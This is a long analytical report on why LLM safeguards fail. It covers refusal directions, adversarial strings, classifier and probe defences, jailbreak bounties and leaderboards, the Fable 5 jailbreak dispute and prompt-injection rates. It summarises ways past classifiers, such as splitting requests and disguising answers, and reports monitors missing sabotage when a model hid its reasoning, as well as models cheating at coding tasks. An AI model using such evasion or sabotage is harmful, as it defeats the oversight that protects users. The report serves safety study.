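The model remained almost as useful. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.8 percent before the deeper training. Its improved resistance to attacks supports the diagnosis, because the training helped even against attacks unlike the training examples. But it helped most against the attack that resembled them, and optimised strings still worked almost one time in five. The model tested, Llama 2, is also more than three years old.

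More recent work has extended the effect of safety training further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety training in stages with standard direct preference optimisation. Averaged over three models, the staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe response.

When safety training is shallow, the model's activations still contain information that an answer is harmful, but this information has too little effect on the next word. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as an answer gets longer. The signal is strongest at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and it appears in the middle of an answer if researchers insert those tokens there.

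### The refusal feature

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in the chat models it tested depended on one direction in activation space, roughly a single pattern of activity inside the model. Suppressing this direction largely disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. If so much of a model's safe behaviour depends on one pattern, an adversarial input can succeed just by keeping that pattern weak.

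Later work has complicated this account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes another 2025 result, which found that refusal and the recognition of harm have different directions, and that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

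Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models worded their refusals.

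Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal, every kind became rare. Models therefore represent refusal in a more complex way than a single direction, but someone with access to the activations can control it almost as easily as if it were one.

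These experiments used small open models that are now one to three years old, and ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't edit its activations. Developers still face a tradeoff, because turning the feature up would make the medical assistant harder to jailbreak but also more likely to refuse patients who ask about their own prescriptions.

### Small changes with large effects

Adversarial inputs predate chatbots, as Millière notes in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*: a small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, even though a person sees no difference.

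A toy classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of a million pixel values by either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and decides by whether the total is positive. If the pixels vary independently by about 1 unit, the total is usually between −2 and 2. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total would be too slight to notice, but it would add 10, far more than enough to reverse most decisions. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they also combine very many inputs.

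Text doesn't allow invisible changes of this kind, because a token is either there or not. Attackers instead use strings that look meaningless to a person but greatly change the model's output, such as the optimised strings in the table above. Shallow safety training makes these strings more effective, since changing the first few words of a response may be enough to bypass it. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, inputs that bring out unwanted behaviour must exist.

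Millière thinks meaningless strings are the lesser problem, because a separate classifier can easily detect them. His main argument is about attacks written as plausible requests in ordinary language, which are much harder to filter out.

### Dispositions and deliberation

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes conflict, as people's duties often do. In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who has to break a promise to prevent a serious accident. Keeping the promise is a duty at first sight, but after weighing everything, the person ought to prevent the accident. Millière argues that people resist most manipulation because they can stop and weigh conflicting demands in this way, and that alignment training doesn't give models the same ability.

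In his view, training on preferences rewards certain responses to certain kinds of prompts. He calls the result shallow because it makes unwanted capabilities harder to reach without removing them, and because it generalises only to prompts like those in the training data. When a new prompt brings two norms into conflict, the model has no process for deciding between them, so its response follows whichever disposition the wording activates more strongly. Developers can patch each attack as they discover it, but there will always be others they haven't yet patched.

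He argues that models can usually identify an implausible story when asked about it directly, and that many successful attacks use plausible stories, so a failure to spot ridiculous stories doesn't explain why models fall for these attacks. A student, for example, might really want help with a debate speech that defends a hateful position. The conflict would then be genuine, and recognising that the student is honest wouldn't resolve it.

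Millière grants the objection that con artists fool people too, but says that this mostly happens when people are rushed, tired or upset and don't deliberate. These conditions don't affect a computer program, so he sees no reason to settle for human levels of resistance.

The argument accounts well for competing aims but is weaker as a general theory of adversarial inputs. Its proponent accepts that deliberation wouldn't stop every attack. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models internally represented planted text as coming from the wrong party, and better moral reasoning wouldn't obviously fix that error.

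His claim that training generalises only locally now looks too strong. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model earned reward for traits such as truthfulness and caution. Compared with a model trained for as long on the usual data, the new one did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly worse on 3. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

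In a narrower version, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. For example, on a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The researchers report that models with this training also resisted adversarial prompts better, though they say they haven't isolated the reason. These results are hard to explain if the model has learned only separate responses to familiar prompts, but they don't show that it weighs norms in the way Millière has in mind.

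### Training models to reason about policies

OpenAI's deliberative alignment is the most direct attempt to supply the missing deliberation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that developers first give a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policies. The model writes out its reasoning and a response, so nobody has to write example answers by hand. Developers then train the final model on the request, reasoning and response, so that it learns to identify the policies that apply without having them in its input. In a second stage, a judge model with access to the policies scores new responses, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

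Millière considers this promising. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, let through less harmful content than earlier models and also wrongly refused fewer legitimate requests. This is consistent with better judgement, since a model that had only become more cautious would refuse more of everything. But o1 still failed against 28 percent of attacks in one benchmark's hardest category. On a public platform where people compete to break models, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning first.

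He also tested DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. It sometimes noted a safety concern in its written reasoning and then gave the harmful content in its answer anyway. In other cases it set out the dangerous information in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. Both models are old by now, but the results raise the question, for newer models too, of whether the written reasoning determines whether a model complies or only accompanies that decision.

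In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on four open reasoning models, one for each, to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probes used activations at the first token of the model's reasoning, before it had written anything informative. Their AUROCs were between 0.84 and 0.95, while a classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance.

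They also stopped the reasoning a fifth of the way through and sampled eight final responses from that point. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of responses that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the responses agree. The average was already below 0.2, about the value for a 95 to 5 split, so the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth. In about 74 percent of the places where the text seemed to switch between refusing and complying, at least 95 percent of the sampled responses already had the same outcome.

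Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for 3 to 30 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. None of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three complied more often with both kinds of request, and the fourth refused more often. Existing methods for improving safety reasoning mostly made the models refuse more harmless requests, with little sign of extra deliberation.

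An early decision isn't always a bad one, since, as Ri and colleagues point out, some requests are so clear that a model has nothing to deliberate about. They also tested fairly small models, the largest with about 20 billion weights, so the leading commercial models may do better. Even so, the finding means that a hospital can't take a page of careful reasoning about drug policy as evidence that the reasoning determined the answer.

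### Making trained behaviour last

Safety training is rarely the last training a model gets. Developers later train it to add skills, and a hospital might fine-tune it on its own guidelines. This later training can undo much of the safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates to the weights its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Fine-tuning most changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, as one would expect if the safety training had mainly affected those tokens. Limiting how far those probabilities could move kept the rate of harmful answers at 4.6 percent after the full fine-tuning run, compared with 88.9 percent without the limit.

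Further training on harmless material can also weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested models taught values from the start of pretraining alongside models trained in more usual ways. After further training on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, all of them gave in to direct harmful requests between 20 and 60 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent. The models with early values still scored higher on tests of values but had no clear advantage in resisting these requests. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry material brought the rate back to about 2 percent for every model.

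*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. The chemistry experiment suggests this is more true of a model's general values than of its refusals.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, extended the idea of recovery training to reinforcement learning. They first made a model misbehave by training it on insecure computer code, which led it to give harmful responses to unrelated questions 29.5 percent of the time. To correct it, they had it continue from the middle of its own earlier bad responses and rewarded it for getting back on track. They then tried to bring the bad behaviour back with up to 18,000 further examples of insecure code:

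| Method of correction | Harmful responses after correction | After 18,000 more bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning from bad beginnings | 1.0% | under 2% |

The advantage was smaller when the misbehaviour had a specific trigger. He and colleagues trained other models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. They then corrected the models and trained them again on 2,000 new examples of cheating. Afterwards, the larger model followed the hint in 21.8 percent of cases if it had been corrected with their method and 35.5 percent if it had been corrected with supervised fine-tuning. In the smaller model, the correction lasted better with supervised fine-tuning. They measured resistance to further training, not to jailbreaks, so a hospital that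 fine-tunes its assistant would still have to repeat the attack tests afterwards, even if the supplier had used the most durable method.

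## How well current safeguards hold under attack

The developers of the best-defended models now combine refusal training with filters and monitors around the model, so an attacker has to get past several systems with the same input. This approach, called defence in depth, has made a few kinds of misuse much harder. It also blocks some harmless requests, and expert testers still find ways through.

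### What each layer catches

If someone plainly asks the medical assistant how to produce a toxin, refusal training will probably stop the request. This training adds no running cost because it is part of the model's weights. If a disguised request gets past it, an input classifier may recognise the disguise. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. It doesn't need to recognise the disguise, since a recipe for a toxin reads much the same whatever prompt produced it, but it can miss an encoded answer.

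Other monitors use the model's internal state or its written reasoning. Probes read activations, which the model already produces, so they add almost no computation. Reasoning monitors read what a model writes before it answers, so they depend on the model writing down what matters. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, which describes a test of sabotage by the model itself. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught all the sabotage, but when the model stopped writing out its reasoning, 9.2 percent went undetected.

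Developers can also store conversations and search them later for misuse, including attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic stores all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days by default. If a hospital used one of these models for patients, the stored traffic would include their questions about their health.

Every filter has a threshold, and lowering it catches more attacks but flags more harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, most of the requests flagged by even an accurate filter are harmless. Suppose 10 in every million requests to the assistant are attempts to get help with a weapon, and a filter catches 95 percent of those and flags 0.05 percent of the rest. For every million requests, it will flag about 510, of which about 500 are harmless.

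### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters built from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, for example, the constitution permits listing common medications but not purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a model without refusal training to write harmless and harmful examples for each topic. They then used software to translate and reword the examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the resulting data. To cover a new threat, a developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

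In one test, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype safeguard, with up to $15,000 on offer for a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response. The prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

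A more practical version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86 to 4.4 percent. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it required 23.7 percent more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that the separate classifiers shared. Some attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others have the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. Cunningham and colleagues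 worry about the difference between the two lower scores because it suggests that attackers could devise disguises that damage the answers even less.

Their solution is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. This costs about 50 percent more to run than the earlier pair, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it and passed on only the exchanges that the first one flagged. A false alarm at the first stage then leads to a second check and not to a refusal, which means that the first stage can afford to be suspicious. In the final system, the first stage is a probe. It gives each token a score from the model's activations, $\phi_t$, and its training uses the average over the last $M$ tokens:

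$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w^{\top}\phi_{t-k} + b\right) ,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that harmful exchanges get high scores. The averaging keeps a single odd token from condemning a whole answer.

The researchers paid people to attack each design. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

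| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Running cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | about 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | about 28 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | under 4 |

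The final design adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month of ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05 percent of harmless requests. At that rate, a hospital that sends 100,000 harmless questions a day would have about 50 blocked, compared with 380 under the older system.

The savings are clear, but the counts are too small to prove that the final design is harder to break. If the first and last designs were equally vulnerable, the last would still have shown at most one vulnerability about 15 percent of the time. A bounty that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the third design to answer all eight questions in full detail, but expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

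### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. None of those systems could therefore have had a worst-case guarantee against misuse.

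Getting past safeguards now takes more effort, at least for the best-defended systems. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one model to answer questions about biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, an expert needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. This comparison covers only two systems, in one of the areas that developers defend most heavily.

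Progress elsewhere has been much slower. Some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, and testers usually found safeguards outside biology much easier to bypass. Even within a category, systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. One reason is that a classifier trained to spot one type of harm may miss others. Another is that topics with few innocent uses are easier to defend. The medical assistant is harder to protect because many people have good reasons to ask about overdoses and drug interactions. A hospital should not assume that defences against bioweapons also protect against poisoning.

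Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest to defend. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't repair copies that other people run.

More capable models aren't reliably safer either. The institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$), and the institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it can decode text that a weaker monitor can't.

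### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, has tried to measure these differences. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 frame a harmful request, 21 add material such as a false claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined into more than 100 million attacks.

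In July 2026, the researchers tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
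|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the experts' attacks were universal, compared with about 6 percent of the random ones. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points that random search found, but more effectively. The two types of attack had similar patterns of success across the models and domains (a rank correlation of 0.93 for the two weaker models).

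The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend with the same toolkit, if any of its attacks is a universal jailbreak. Nobody broke either model at that price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It says that the team tested a sample of accessible attacks and held some back, and that the dollar figures measure difficulty and aren't market prices.

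Timm and colleagues deliberately limited the toolkit to fixed attacks. Its most important omission is methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model, which are often more powerful. A model could withstand all 1,500 attacks and still fail against someone who learns from each refusal.

In the technical report, $58 is enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in at least one domain, but the announcement also exaggerates this to every domain. The report's expert-guided attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, they produced about as many as on Grok 4.3 or more, so a new release can fix one weakness without fixing the others.

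These prices describe models from July, and Google has since released Gemini 4. But the large gap between companies matters whichever model is currently weakest, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. If the medical assistant refuses to help a poisoner, the hospital has kept its promise, but the intended victim may be no safer.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

People who agree that a jailbreak exists may still disagree about how serious it is. This happened in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that later withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

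Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It gave a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected organisations that defend software, because the underlying model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the public version, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said this affected under 5 percent of sessions, but it also rerouted most requests related to biology and chemistry. A medical assistant built on Fable 5 might often have given patients Opus 4.8's answers.

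Before Fable's release, outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the UK AI Security Institute got further, developing a jailbreak in a few hours for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, the jailbreak also worked for some multi-step actions, but the testers couldn't get the model to complete a long attack. The institute warned that these were interim results from a compressed test in a new setting, so the times aren't comparable with those from its earlier tests.

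On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

#### The government's position

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named a danger but did not describe the evidence for it. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he feared military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

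One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports officials' concern that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. According to the article, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official accused Anthropic of not taking the request for fixes seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said the first call had included no details, only a request to withdraw the model within 90 minutes.

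In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before Congress. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, attributing the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as potential and narrow, and said it had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect the ones that succeed. It said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the industry would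 have to stop releasing new models. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

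That is good evidence that the published example was not dangerous in itself. It doesn't settle whether the same technique could have unlocked harder tasks, as the officials claimed. The government hasn't published evidence for this claim, and the main source for the opposite view is Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This fits poorly with Kessler's account, in which the same centre was responsible for assessing the risk.

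#### The new filter and the return to service

Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. On June 26, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. Lutnick credited two weeks of close work with the company, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

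The repair had two drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also points out that the filter detects a particular kind of request and leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so it does not protect against undiscovered techniques.

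Some false alarms were deliberate, because Anthropic had set its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only that band. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this minor kind. A wider margin provides more protection but also blocks more legitimate work.

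Anthropic has since relaxed its safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, promises that the cybersecurity filters will intervene about 60 percent less often per coding session. The biology filters, which had been a particular problem for medical users, now activate 85 percent less often on harmless basic questions about biology and medicine. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. So within three months, Anthropic was openly permitting most of what the disputed jailbreak had obtained.

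Further tests, including some by outside organisations, found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the newer filters, but the model's own refusals had not improved. The system card for Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, reports that it rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version, the classifiers still send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5.

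The dispute also led to a proposed scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. The scale would give companies and governments common terms, but they would still need to agree on the facts, and in June they disagreed about those two criteria.

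### Prompt injection against agents

The filters on Fable 5 screen for dangerous subjects, so they are of limited use against prompt injection. An injected instruction to forward a patient's records need not mention a weapon or a software flaw. Agents rely mainly on training to ignore such instructions, along with separate safeguards for particular products.

Attack success rates have fallen quickly in 2026, but they vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that, according to the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

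If those attempts had been independent, the attacker's success rate would have passed 78.6 percent by the eighth. It rose much more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to exploit and others resisted nearly every attempt.

More recent models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives these success rates after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan:

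| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters, and their rates are almost equal, which is consistent with the filters doing little against injections. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. Digital Applied reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8.

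Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a large improvement, although the result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2 percent.

These figures all come from tests of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic published most of the figures, so they don't indicate how a hospital's assistant would do if it ran on another company's model. The hospital should ask any supplier for attackers' success rate after many attempts, because someone who plants instructions in a web page about statins can practise on their own account with the same model and publish the page only once the attack works.

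## Whether the two weaknesses share a cause

Several research groups argue that hallucination and vulnerability to attack are one problem. If so, fixing either weakness should reduce the other. Experiments on small open models give the idea some support, but their results conflict on whether making a model more truthful makes it easier or harder to misuse.

### Making a model state a chosen falsehood

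Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the claim in *LLM Lies*, where they called hallucinations another form of adversarial example, like the altered images that fool classifiers. They collected common-sense questions that two small open models answered correctly and made up a false answer to each, such as "Barry Diller founded Apple". They then used a program to search for changes to each question that made the false answer more probable.

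When the program replaced only some of the question's tokens, Vicuna-7B gave the chosen false answer 92 percent of the time and the Llama 2 chat model 54 percent. When it started from random tokens instead, the rates were 81 and 31 percent. All four rates are multiples of 1/26, rounded to the nearest percent, so the test probably had only 26 questions.

An adversary can therefore cause a false statement even when the model has the right answer. Ordinary hallucinations may arise differently, though. In several of the published examples, the altered question contains part of the false answer. The question about Apple includes "Barry", and the question that led a model to name London as the capital of France includes "UK". These fragments probably gave the model a cue, which is absent when a model invents a stranger's birthday.

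Yao and colleagues also offer a theorem about a single attention block, the component that combines information from different tokens. It states that suitable changes to the input can produce any output. The proof replaces the embedding of every input token with $e_t$, the embedding of the desired token. The block's output is a weighted average whose weights $A_{ij}$ add up to 1, so

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_V e_t = W_V e_t ,$$

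where $W_V$ is a matrix set in training. This is correct, but it amounts to rewriting the whole input. A calculator is vulnerable in the same sense, since anyone can make it display any number by choosing the right sum.

Their defence gives a better reason to connect the two weaknesses. It blocks a response if the model's probabilities for the first token are too spread out. At one threshold, it let through all the original questions and stopped 62 percent of the altered ones and 46 percent of the random strings. Many attacks therefore left the model unsure, as it often is when it guesses at an ordinary question, though the uncertainty could have a different cause in each case.

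### False premises and pressure from users

A harmless question asked in good faith can also lead to a false answer. If a patient asks the medical assistant how many days ibuprofen takes to clear a bacterial infection, naming a number is the easiest way to give the patient what they asked for, even though ibuprofen doesn't treat bacterial infections.

If someone who wanted to embarrass the hospital typed the same question, it would count as an adversarial input. The model would receive identical tokens and be as likely to give a false answer. In cases like this, the two weaknesses differ only in the asker's intent, which the model can't observe.

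Pressure over several messages can have a similar effect. *Squish and Release* (2026) distinguishes models that lack a fact from models that have it but go along with a false statement under pressure. It attributes the second failure to suppression of a working safety circuit in the top quarter of the model's layers. If that is right, this failure closely resembles a jailbreak, because the model has what it needs to object but the conversation stops it.

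Leading models now mostly keep a correct answer when a user challenges it, but an outdated document can still make them abandon one, with no attacker involved. Deliberately publishing a false page might have the same effect.

### Neurons linked to false answers and compliance

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a shared mechanism inside six open models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion weights. They studied neurons, the individual units in the layers that process each token separately. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. They then measured how much neuron $j$ contributed to its layer's output at token $t$:

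$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert} ,$$

where $h_t$ is the layer's whole output and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. From these contributions, a classifier learned to predict whether an answer was false, with a penalty for using many neurons. The neurons it treated as signs of a false answer are the H-neurons. They make up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

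On new trivia questions, the classifiers that used H-neurons were right 70 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron classifiers usually also worked on questions about invented things, but for Llama 3.1 8B they did worse than the random-neuron classifiers.

The researchers next multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, give up correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests that used known jailbreaks. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, the same tendency leads an assistant to invent a dose for a patient and to help a poisoner.

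The effects were modest. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If the unit is percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, as the charts suggest, going from switching the neurons off to tripling their activity adds about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Compliance also didn't always rise steadily. In the smallest model, the tendency to give in to objections first rose and then fell.

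Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with random neurons when predicting errors, but they describe no such comparison for the interventions, and tripling the activity of other neurons might also disrupt refusal. Their test with misleading documents is also a doubtful measure of over-compliance. They count following a counterfactual document as a failure, whereas Bang and colleagues count contradicting the supplied document as a hallucination. A hospital that asks for a summary of its own protocol would want the model to follow the document.

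Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of the work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. The selected neurons again predicted errors, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97. But switching off nine of them in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia only from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, and switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. More than half of the drop may therefore be unrelated to hallucination.

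It is also odd that switching off "hallucination neurons" made the model less accurate. This may be because Cavus and colleagues scored abstentions as wrong, so a model that guessed less could score lower.

Their other checks suggest that the classifier picks a few neurons from a larger group that carries the same signal. Of the 22 selected neurons they examined in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier didn't select, and none was selected for all three sets of questions. Cavus and colleagues didn't retest sycophancy or jailbreaks, so the evidence that these neurons link hallucination to misuse still comes only from the original experiment.

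### When steering towards truth weakens refusal

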